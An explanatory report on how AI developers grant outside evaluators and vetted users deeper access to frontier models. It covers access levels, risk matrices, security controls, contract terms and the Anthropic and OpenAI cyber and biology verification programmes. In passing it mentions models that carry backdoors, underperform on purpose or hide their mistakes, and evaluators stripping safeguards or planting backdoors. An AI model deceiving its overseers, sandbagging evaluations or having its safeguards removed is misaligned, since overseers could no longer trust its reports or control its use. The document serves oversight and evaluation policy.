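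Access Level 3 is white-box access. Evaluators can read and change the model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it runs, and can fine-tune it towards goals they choose. They can also test the classifiers separately and read the developer's full internal test reports. This gives them the best chance of finding backdoors or catching a model that underperforms on purpose, since its activations may contain evidence that is missing from its answers. They need more than 20 business days to do this work. However, the evidence for white-box methods comes from models with public weights. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model.

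They consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for the leading developers, which have already offered parts of it. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models and see token probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown classifier scores to British and American government testers. Routinely offering all of Level 2 would take more staff and planning, but these examples make it hard to argue that it is technically impossible.

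Extra access of one kind can partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, an evaluator with only two weeks can get more precise results from token probabilities than from repeated questions. But two weeks is too short to read a large set of internal reports, and no amount of documentation will reveal a backdoor that only white-box methods can find.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

Deeper access also gives a dishonest or careless evaluator more to steal or leak. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to assess these dangers for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts, including some from AI developers, and Google supported the project. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. "High" means an attack would be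 much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited.

| Access | Model theft | Copying the method | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Harmful use | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
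| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and standing instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
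| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Servers and computing | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"Copying the method" means learning enough about a developer's training process to build a similar model. Theft includes distillation, which means training a new model on the original model's answers, so even an evaluator who can only send queries poses a medium risk of theft.

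Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access, with four high risk ratings. An evaluator with this access could remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor. Reading the internals mainly raises the risk of theft and accidental exposure. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts are a risk for most types of access in the table, so Hurel and colleagues want developers to manage logins and accounts carefully in every evaluation, even modest ones.

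The ratings are expert opinion, and some are debatable. Hurel and colleagues conclude that queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, but their table gives each of these a high rating and gives no high rating to settings and standing instructions. They also acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of their real examples don't involve evaluators, such as the theft of access tokens from a sales chatbot. The matrix helps a developer work out what could go wrong with a particular type of access, but it doesn't measure how often evaluators have caused harm.

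The two frameworks also use the same level names for different things. Charnock and colleagues include the full chain of thought and the standing instructions in Level 1, while Hurel and colleagues put both in Level 2. A developer could honestly promise "Level 1 access" under either definition, so an evaluator should have the agreement list the specific items to be provided.

### Controls that make deeper access safer

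Hurel and colleagues match most of the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls. Developers are responsible for the technical controls and share responsibility for most of the others with evaluators.

- Against theft, the developer can keep the weights in a secure computing environment that does not allow exports, log each session and mark the model's outputs so that copies are traceable. The contract can require evaluators to destroy their data afterwards.
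- To stop an evaluator from copying its methods, the developer can limit the connection to the agreed task and watch for suspicious patterns of queries.
- Jailbreaks call for isolated fine-tuning, short testing windows and an agreed way to report what the testers find.
- For harmful use, the main controls are vetting evaluators and a duty to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours.
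- Data-loss prevention tools, staff training and a duty to report incidents reduce accidental exposure.
- Hardware security keys and checks on the evaluator's own security protect logins, and accounts that expire automatically solve most of the problem of lingering access.

"Developer Responsibilities in the Limited Release of Powerful Generative Models" has no entry for tampering in its list of controls, although tampering is one of the main dangers of letting outsiders change a model. Isolated fine-tuning, which the paper lists under jailbreaks, would address much of this danger. If evaluators work on a separate copy of the model and the developer deletes it afterwards, the evaluators' changes never reach anyone else.

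### Why developers hold back, and the replies

Developers worry that outside evaluation could expose valuable secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from token probabilities alone, so even grey-box access reveals some information. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can run many in-depth tests through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work under supervision on the developer's premises. They point out that other industries already use document rooms, escorts and temporary accounts for outside inspectors.

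A more serious worry is that the test itself produces dangerous information. A list of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements (contracts that forbid evaluators from sharing what they learn), access limited to what each person needs, and records of who did what. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it. The remaining danger is a reason for the developer to choose evaluators carefully and check their security, but not to refuse evaluation.

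Some information that developers withhold might help competitors more than criminals. The capabilities of Anthropic's models had been rising faster in the period before Mythos Preview, and the company attributed this to human research, not AI assistance. It called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive, so it gave outside reviewers more detail. This is a reasonable compromise, though the public must rely on reviewers whom the developer chose.

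Outside testing also takes staff time and can delay a release. The model may change so much during a 20-day test that the results no longer apply to the version customers get. Charnock and colleagues recommend using standard terms, so the parties don't negotiate from scratch each time, and assigning one staff member to coordinate the work. Developers could also start earlier and let evaluators prepare on unfinished versions.

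Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often submit to outside assessments that the law doesn't require. This is one of their weaker arguments, because the fact that developers find some outside testing worthwhile at the level of access they now choose to give is weak evidence that they would find deeper access worthwhile. The better argument is that the public suffers the harm from a missed danger, so developers will tend to give that harm too little weight in their own decisions.

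### Who controls the findings?

Confidentiality agreements are normal in outside evaluation, and some secrecy is clearly justified, such as withholding a working jailbreak until the developer has fixed it. An agreement becomes a problem when it also covers conclusions that embarrass the developer, or lets the developer decide whether the evaluator may say anything at all.

The contract terms that Hurel and colleagues list mostly protect the developer. They include clauses on intellectual property, prompt private disclosure, destruction of data and an end date. None gives the evaluator a right to publish. Destroying the data could even make a published finding harder to defend, because the evaluator would no longer have the transcripts. A fairer agreement would let the developer check a draft for dangerous details and trade secrets within a fixed period, but would bar it from vetoing the conclusions.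 Software security researchers already do something similar when they tell a company about a flaw in private and publish after a deadline, commonly 90 days.

Much of what the public learns about pre-release tests comes from the developer's own system card. Anthropic printed METR's doubts about its Mythos 5 test at some length, along with the UK institute's warning that its results were interim. But the summary at the front of the card mentions only that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. A reader who stops there would not learn that METR had wanted more time and information. Anthropic also leaves some testers unnamed, so readers cannot ask them whether they agree with its account.

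### The Sora protest

In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, protested the terms of that access by putting a tool on the website Hugging Face that let anyone make videos through their access. OpenAI shut off early access for everyone about three hours later.

The artists wrote in an open letter that OpenAI had invited them to be early testers, red-teamers and creative partners, but they felt the company was using them to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists, which they called "art washing". They wrote that hundreds of artists were testing the product and giving feedback unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion, while a few would win a chance to have their films screened. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They were not against AI as an artistic tool.

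OpenAI answered that taking part was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. That is a fair answer to anyone who only wanted to play with Sora, but it is less convincing for people whom the company had asked to look for faults. Looking for faults is work, and OpenAI's control over what they shared could keep the faults hidden. The artists' response also caused problems, because it opened the tool to strangers OpenAI had not vetted, and other testers lost their access.

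A developer can avoid much of this by separating the role of tester from that of promoter. It should give testers a contract, payment and clear rules on what they may publish, and it should tell people invited to promote the model that this is why they were invited.

### Protection from legal action

Good-faith research on safeguards often looks like misuse. A researcher who tries to get weapon instructions from a model, in order to report the failure, may break the developer's terms and lose their account. They may also fear a lawsuit under computer-misuse laws.

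In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith research that follows agreed rules. The legal part is a commitment not to sue researchers who follow the rules for disclosing what they find. The technical part protects their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers. Without this protection, a company could keep its promise not to sue and still end the research by closing the account.

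Hurel and colleagues include liability waivers and safe-harbour terms for good-faith research among their recommended contract clauses, alongside a duty to report dangerous abilities to the developer within hours. These protections support the duty, because people report problems more readily when reporting can't be used against them.

A developer that offers a safe harbour can waive only its own claims, so the promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems a test might affect. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and its definition of security research may not cover a study of political bias, for example.

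Under limited release, independent researchers can't test a model without an invitation, so a promise to protect them is of little use until the developer gives them access. Such a promise would matter more to approved users who find a fault during other work. For example, a bank's analyst who notices that a model is hiding its mistakes should be able to investigate and report this without risking the bank's access, subject to any confidentiality terms the bank has signed.

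### Pay and care for testers

How a developer pays testers affects what they look for. A bounty pays only for success, which works well when faults are fairly common. Against strong safeguards, a skilled tester may work for weeks and earn nothing. When nobody had succeeded in Anthropic's private contest on Fable 5, the company kept people interested by continuing the work as red-teaming paid by the hour. Hourly pay also covers reports of failed attacks, which are useful too.

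Payment can compromise an evaluator's independence if most of its income comes from one developer. But unpaid work would limit testing to people who can afford it. The developer can reduce this conflict of interest by agreeing on the fee in advance and paying it whatever the evaluator finds. Both sides should also disclose the arrangement when they publish the results.

Some testers spend their days reading or viewing material about sexual abuse, violence and suicide. OpenAI's paper on external red teaming acknowledges that this can cause psychological harm, and recommends informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. Data labelling carries a similar risk. In January 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a safety filter. Several told the magazine the work had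 left them with lasting distress.

Anthropic says it uses only data-work platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe working practices. It sets out its wellness standards in its contracts with those platforms, so prospective testers can't learn what to expect from its public statement. At a minimum, a developer should warn testers what they may see and let them refuse a topic without losing pay. It can also blur images by default, limit the hours anyone spends on the worst material and pay for counselling, including after the contract ends.

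## How are applicants screened?

A developer usually chooses its outside evaluators one at a time and often knows them already, but a trusted access programme takes applications from strangers. The developer therefore has to check who each applicant is, whether their work is real, whether they can keep the access secure, and whether the work needs this level of access.

An applicant can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, a criminal may hold a valid passport, a hospital with a genuine security team may let several people share one password, and an honest, careful bank may ask for permission to write exploits when its staff only need to review code.

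Banks call the first check "know your customer" (KYC). KYC involves checking a customer's identity and business both before and during service, so it also covers part of the second check. When the customer is a company, it is usually called "know your business" (KYB).

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work beyond everyday tasks such as reviewing code and patching known flaws. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes those blocks for people the company has vetted. At first the program had one access level and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos went to the partners in Project Glasswing. In October, Anthropic replaced that single level with three tiers, each of which includes the Mythos models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). A lone researcher and a bank's attack team can therefore use the same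 model, but the safeguards allow more in some tiers than in others.

The help page for applicants, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, gave these terms in early December 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
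| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |

Individuals must prove their identity with a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation's owner or administrator applies on its behalf and also supplies its legal name, address and business registration number.

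The tiers differ most in the evidence of real work that applicants must provide. Applicants for Defense Access only have to describe their security work, but those for Red Team Access have to document it, with the documents depending on their type of organisation.

- A company's in-house red team must show that the company has a security programme. A current ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate would do, as would a bug bounty that has paid outsiders to report flaws for at least 12 months. The company also names the team and its lead, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it shows the team's skill through certifications, public work or a redacted test report.
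- A government red team needs the same evidence about its team and tests, but not the proof of a security programme.
- A security firm needs only one item from a short list. The list includes an accreditation such as CREST, and a recent CVE credit, which means that the public catalogue of software flaws names the firm as the finder of one.
- A smaller firm with nothing on that list needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted document or client reference from the past year.

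The CVE route looks too easy. Many catalogued flaws are minor, and a patient criminal group could register a company, report a minor flaw and earn a credit. Anthropic's reviewers can still reject such a company, since meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, but they would need some other reason to suspect it. Anthropic does ask for evidence that its reviewers can look up themselves, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

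For the security check, applicants formally declare that they have the controls in place. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, where a user needs a second proof besides a password. Applicants must also replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret code that lets software use the model, and anyone who copies it can use the model too. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys and will require a second proof that a fake login page can't capture.

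Red Team Access already requires that stronger kind of login. Organisations must also attest that they use company accounts and company-controlled devices, limit outgoing network connections and run background checks. Specialized Access adds malware protection on managed devices, as well as single sign-on, which lets staff reach all their work tools through the employer's central login.

Anthropic checks applicants' need most strictly for Specialized Access, the highest tier. Applicants must list the activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access and show that they are authorized to test systems of this kind. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Running a power grid isn't a sufficient reason for Specialized Access, because Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure.

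Anthropic checks need much less strictly for small organisations. On its Team plan, which is meant for them, Defense Access applies to every user, so a company's accountant gets the same relaxed safeguards as its security analyst. Larger customers can assign access by role or workspace, and Anthropic advises them not to give it to people who don't do security work.

Two days is little time to investigate an applicant, though this is easier to defend for a tier that doesn't cover exploit development. Applicants waiting for a decision on a higher tier get access to a lower one if they qualify for it. By default, approval covers only internal work, so a penetration-testing firm must apply again before using the model for clients.

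### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders some of OpenAI's general models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for cybersecurity, and is meant for work such as penetration testing and exploit development. Anthropic varies only the safeguards between its tiers, while OpenAI varies the model as well.

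Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. According to OpenAI's setup instructions, they first secure their account by registering at least two sign-in methods, including a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. The new settings disable passwords and codes sent by email or text message. Applicants go through the identity check only after securing their account, and passing both steps doesn't guarantee approval.

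Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains why applicants need both an identity check and a passkey. The identity check, which OpenAI runs through a company called Persona, links a real person to the account using a government ID and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device. This check can't stop someone from stealing a password later. The passkey protects the account at each later login because the secret it holds stays on the device.

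OpenAI announced that the key requirement would start on 1 September, and later gave existing users until 1 October to comply. Under the requirement, anyone who loses both their sign-in methods and their recovery keys may never get back into their account.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a separate route for organisations. They fill in a form and complete a know-your-business (KYB) check with Persona. OpenAI then assesses their suitability and tells them whether they qualify for Blue, Red or both. Organisations with Red access must enforce single sign-on. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest cybersecurity model, requires a further approval. By default, organisations that use it through the API must also list the IP addresses they will connect from, which makes a stolen key much less useful to someone elsewhere.

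OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Unlike the four checks, this criterion measures the benefit of granting access. It makes sense for a developer with limited capacity, but it will tend to favour large, well-known organisations over small ones that are just as trustworthy. OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase alone won't give them access.

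### What the Daybreak tiers unlock

Blue removes the separate screening that can block cybersecurity requests, but does not change the model's trained refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol, to refuse less often.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. In Red, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. In one example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a tool that would bypass a Mac's password store and decrypt the browser's cookies.

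OpenAI built this test from the kind of work it reserves for Red, so Blue's poor results don't show how much it helps with malware analysis or incident response, which are what the tier is for. The test also measures how readily a model complies with requests, and a more compliant model doesn't always perform better. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue performed best on a difficult test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine within the standard limit on the number of steps. A team that mainly wants to find bugs may therefore have little need for Red.

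That was the position in August. OpenAI has since released newer general models, and Blue does less for them:

| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
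| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Someone with only Blue approval gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as the public. OpenAI now requires the stricter of its two screening processes for its stronger general models, even though they aren't specialised cybersecurity models.

After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for chosen staff or projects. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user also turns it on when a task calls for it. This extends the check on need from the applicant to each task, although the user decides whether a task needs it.

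### How biology changes the checks

Professional biologists often can't do their ordinary work with a public model, while software developers can do most of theirs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when someone asks the public Fable 5 about virology, toxicology or molecular design, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. The company later made its filters more precise, so they interrupt 85% fewer harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Research and development in the life sciences stayed restricted, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

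Anthropic screens scientists through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it built with the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in August 2026. When Claude Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic planned to admit more scientists. The programme relaxes only the biology safeguards, and the Cyber Verification Program relaxes only the cybersecurity ones. If a drug company's security team passes the cybersecurity checks, the biology safeguards still apply to the company's chemists.

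Organisations that want to use OpenAI's general models for biology apply through a form called *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models, has two access tiers, each with its own review. Discovery covers everyday science such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research covers frontier work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that monitoring is stricter for Discovery, possibly because OpenAI relies more on screening for Research.

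OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another route, in which OpenAI pays for trusted developers to use GPT-Rosalind in tools for detecting outbreaks and preparing for pandemics. The company starts with the use it wants to encourage, then looks for suitable developers.

All four checks work differently for biology models. The applicant is normally an institution, so the person applying must also prove that they belong to it and can speak for it. Companies applying for GPT-Rosalind need organisational verification, and a verified owner or administrator must give the final acceptance. University labs in the United States that aren't covered by an enterprise agreement apply through their principal investigator, the scientist who runs the lab, and approval doesn't extend to the rest of the university.

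It is harder to show that work is legitimate in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can produce written permission from the system's owner, and an attack without permission is usually a crime. Influenza has no comparable owner who could authorise a study of how it spreads. OpenAI instead requires the research to fit the institution's mission. A veterinary school working on bird flu would meet this standard, but a marketing agency would not. The standard is vaguer than an owner's permission, and it can't distinguish between two projects at the same school when one is much more dangerous.

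When screening applicants' security, OpenAI pays particular attention to insiders. Its biology form asks applicants to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, review who has access, and run background checks where appropriate. They must also name someone responsible for insider threats. An earlier scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, weighed an institution's biosafety as well as its security controls, which is sensible because a lab with good security can still handle microbes carelessly.

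The last check is whether a biologist needs the restricted model at all. GPT-Rosalind's separate tiers help, since a lab that only wants to analyse its data can use Discovery. There is good reason to be stricter than in cybersecurity, because the human body can't be patched the way software often can after someone leaks an exploit. But delays also hurt biologists more, because the public models refuse to help with more of their ordinary work.

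### A worked example

In a hypothetical trusted access programme, 10 of the 10,000 applicants are malicious. Screening stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 9 | About 500 | About 509 |
| Admitted | 1 | About 9,490 | About 9,491 |

The screening catches 90% of malicious applicants, but one gets in, and about 500 of the 9,990 honest applicants are turned away. Roughly 98% of the people rejected are therefore honest. Malicious applicants are so rare that even a small error rate among honest applicants produces far more wrongful rejections than correct ones.

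Screening still reduces the share of malicious users from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 approved users. Whether that is worth 500 wrongful rejections depends on how much damage the nine rejected malicious applicants would have done and what the 500 would have achieved with the model. The developer should probably accept the wrongful rejections if each malicious user could shut down a hospital, but probably not if the public model already gives an attacker most of the same help.

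Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a second try would reduce the number of honest applicants rejected from 500 to about 25, but reapplying would also help attackers. A malicious applicant with a 10% chance each time would have a 52% chance of getting in within seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷), which would take six weeks.

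Repeated attempts aren't independent. Reviewers can compare a new application with the old one, and an honest researcher who has no certificate this week won't have one next week either. Both effects make a second attempt less useful than calculated. A developer should therefore tell honest applicants what was missing, but without so much detail that dishonest applicants learn which document to forge.

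The example also counts applicants, but approving one organisation can give many of its staff access. If one in 1,000 employees were malicious too, a red team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of including at least one. Anthropic lets organisations add only people from the team named in their application, and relies on the employer to check those people's backgrounds.

### Why identity checks don't reveal intent

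Know-your-customer (KYC) checks can show that a person exists and that an account belongs to them, but not what they plan to do with it. A penetration tester who also sells exploits to criminals can pass an accurate check with a real passport, employer and certificates. So can someone who applies honestly but loses their job a few months later and takes revenge on their employer.

The person using an account may also not be the person who passed the check. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempted misuse of AI models involved stolen or misappropriated logins belonging to business customers. This was hard to detect without monitoring how the accounts were used. Asking applicants for more documents wouldn't have helped, because the customers were who they said they were.

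Identity checks also make it harder for one person to open many accounts or to return under a new name after a ban, and they give investigators a starting point. They deter people who are afraid of getting caught, but are much less effective against a government's hackers, who may have convincing false papers and little fear of arrest.

An applicant's past work is better evidence of intent than a passport. Someone who has reported flaws privately for ten years, and waited for companies to fix them, has shown how they behave when they hold dangerous information. Such a record can't guarantee what an applicant will do next, and newcomers don't have one.

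OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with other safeguards. This is the right way to think about screening. It reduces the number of dangerous users the developer has to catch later, but a developer that treats approval as proof of good intent is less likely to notice dangerous users who were approved.

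### What applicants give up

Applicants hand over identity documents, and sometimes an image of their face, to a developer or its contractor. They may then work under closer observation than an ordinary customer. The French trade publication LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as an exchange in which specialists accept more surveillance to get the models without their filters. (Some filters remain in every tier.)

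Some security researchers work under pseudonyms because their findings have embarrassed companies or governments, and they may not want to give their legal names when they apply. A list of the legal names of people who study exploits would be valuable to anyone who wanted to target them, and the developer or its contractor could lose it in a breach.

Banks collect the same identity documents, and nobody has to apply for access. But applying becomes less voluntary as the restricted models pull further ahead of the public ones, because a professional who refuses the check may fall behind competitors who accept it. Developers could reduce the privacy risk by having the contractor confirm only that the check succeeded, and then delete the images. They should also tell applicants, before they upload anything, who will hold the documents and for how long. These measures wouldn't help a researcher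 who can't safely give a legal name to anyone.

### Independent researchers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for its more permissive tiers. Suppose an independent researcher finds a flaw in a phone's operating system, and the manufacturer asks for proof that an attacker could use it. Anthropic's Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is real, which may include a simple demonstration. A full exploit falls under Red Team Access, which the researcher can't apply for. OpenAI makes exceptions for some individuals but offers no way to request one. Under Blue alone, the researcher would get standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

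The companies have reasons for this rule, since an organisation can supervise its staff, check their backgrounds and lose its reputation if one of them misuses the model, while an individual has no one supervising them. But organisations also have more people who could misuse the access or lose a login. An independent researcher with a long public record may well be safer than a year-old company with two certified testers, but only the company can apply for Red Team Access.

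Developers can help some of the people they exclude without giving them the restricted model. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched free, regular security scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help defend critical infrastructure. It also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest patches for a person to review. These services give recipients much of the protective benefit without letting them direct the model freely.

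They are less useful to people who examine other people's software. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library can sign up for scans of it, but a researcher who suspects a flaw in a commercial router can't sign up on the manufacturer's behalf. Independent researchers have often found flaws that manufacturers missed or preferred not to look for, so the public loses out too.

A better rule would let individuals qualify for advanced work through their record. The developer could ask for several credited discoveries, references from companies that received their reports, and the same hardware key that OpenAI requires. It could then approve a single project for a fixed time. Reviewing individuals would take longer than checking a company's accreditation, and it still wouldn't help beginners. But researchers would no longer have to join or found a company to qualify.

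### Taking applicants at their word

Much of the security check relies on the applicant's own statements. Someone who intends to misuse a model will also be willing to lie on the application. An honest applicant can also give a wrong answer. For example, a manager may attest that the company runs background checks without knowing that it skips them for contractors.

An organisation that makes false statements can lose its access and face legal claims. These penalties matter much less to a front company set up just to apply than to an established bank.

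Anthropic and OpenAI have started to replace some attestations with technical controls. Anthropic's Console, where customers manage their programming access, keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. Red Team and Specialized Access require API keys to be turned off. If an organisation exceeds its cap of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI confirms that an individual has registered a suitable hardware key before they can continue to the identity check, and it verifies an organisation's security setup before allowing it to use GPT-6 Cyber.

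Background checks and insider-threat plans are harder to enforce with software. The developer could ask a random sample of approved organisations for records of them, with names removed where the law requires it. If it audited one in 20 each year, most would never be audited, but each would have a reason to keep its records in order. The developer should first audit the teams with access to the most dangerous capabilities. With a cap of 25 users in each Specialized organisation, it could feasibly check every one of them.

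## What must approved users agree to, and who is liable for misuse?

A developer can't check everything an applicant tells it, so it also makes approved users sign extra terms. For Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme it now calls Daybreak, OpenAI uses a Participant Addendum that adds six clauses to its ordinary business contract. In August 2026, the full text appeared in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of the application page, with most of the legal terms in English. By late November, OpenAI had renamed the form and may have revised the terms, but its current setup guide still limits access to internal security work.

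### OpenAI's six clauses

Under the addendum, the customer guarantees that the answers in its application are "true and correct in all respects" and must tell OpenAI in writing if anything material changes. A false answer is a material breach of contract. The employee who submits the form declares only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable enquiries. The customer's guarantee has no such qualification, so the customer bears the risk of innocent mistakes as well as lies.

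The clause on approved uses limits access to "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes" and to the customer's own staff. It excludes uses that "may cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access". A literal reading could exclude some ordinary penetration tests, because even an authorised test can crash a server. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend that, since the same clause mentions real-world security testing as a purpose of the programme. But if a test goes badly, the customer bears the risk that OpenAI will decide it was never an approved use.

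The terms also ban "cyber abuse", which includes credential theft, malware, denial-of-service attacks and help for sanctioned groups. The ban exempts defensive work such as malware analysis and responsible disclosure, as long as it doesn't enable real-world harm, target live systems without permission or give practical help to abusers. It isn't clear whether the exemption would still apply if a researcher wrote an exploit for a legitimate purpose and a thief stole and used it, so customers have to consider what other people could do with their results.

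The customer is also responsible for everything that anyone, including a thief, does with its approved credentials, which are its organisation ID, API keys and user IDs. It may not share the credentials with third parties, or sell access to the model's capabilities, without OpenAI's written consent. Under OpenAI's addendum, the customer must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has used the credentials without permission, or that its own staff have used them for an unapproved purpose. The ordinary contract requires only "prompt" notice of unauthorised access the customer actually knows about, and state law doesn't require a company that loses a password to tell the developer.

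OpenAI can take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion", to protect its services or business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or add conditions. Its powers under the ordinary Services Agreement, published in May 2025, are much narrower. That agreement lets OpenAI suspend service for a violation, a legal requirement or a security emergency, but OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow and to restore service once the customer has fixed the problem. The addendum doesn't expressly cancel those promises, so a customer could argue that they still apply. A hospital that relies on the model during a cyberattack should still plan for losing access without warning.

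### Indemnity without a cap

The last clause is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If OpenAI has to pay a third party for harm that arose from use of the credentials in violation of the addendum, the customer must reimburse OpenAI for that payment and its reasonable legal fees. The clause also removes every limit on the customer's liability under the addendum.

The indemnity changes less than it seems to, because the ordinary agreement's liability cap never applied to indemnities, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. That cap limits each side's liability to what the customer paid OpenAI over the previous 12 months. A January 2026 version of the agreement, quoted by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, has the same exceptions. The addendum adds unlimited liability for OpenAI's own losses.

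Suppose a customer that paid OpenAI $200,000 last year waits a week to report a stolen key, and the delay costs OpenAI $3 million. The ordinary agreement would limit OpenAI's claim to $200,000 unless the delay amounted to gross negligence, but under the addendum OpenAI could claim the full $3 million. If an ordinary mistake by OpenAI cost the customer $3 million, the customer could still recover no more than $200,000.

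OpenAI promises customers its own indemnity, mainly against claims that its services infringe intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, exclude previews and early-access offerings from this indemnity. A company that joins a limited release should therefore ask whether the model is labeled as either one.

It is reasonable to make customers pay for misuse by their own staff, since they choose those staff and can supervise them. But unlimited liability may discourage customers from reporting incidents that OpenAI needs to know about. A customer that reports a stolen key gives OpenAI evidence for a claim against itself, so its lawyers may want several days to review the wording. OpenAI could reduce this problem by restoring the liability cap for customers who report promptly and cooperate. The indemnity is also worth only as much as the customer can pay, which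 may be nothing if the customer is a front company.

Government bodies don't have to give the indemnity if the law forbids them to. OpenAI's extra terms for government access restrict use further, to defensive work for an approved government mission, environment or protected infrastructure, and forbid offensive operations. A contractor can't use government access to secure its own corporate network.

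### Work for clients and customers

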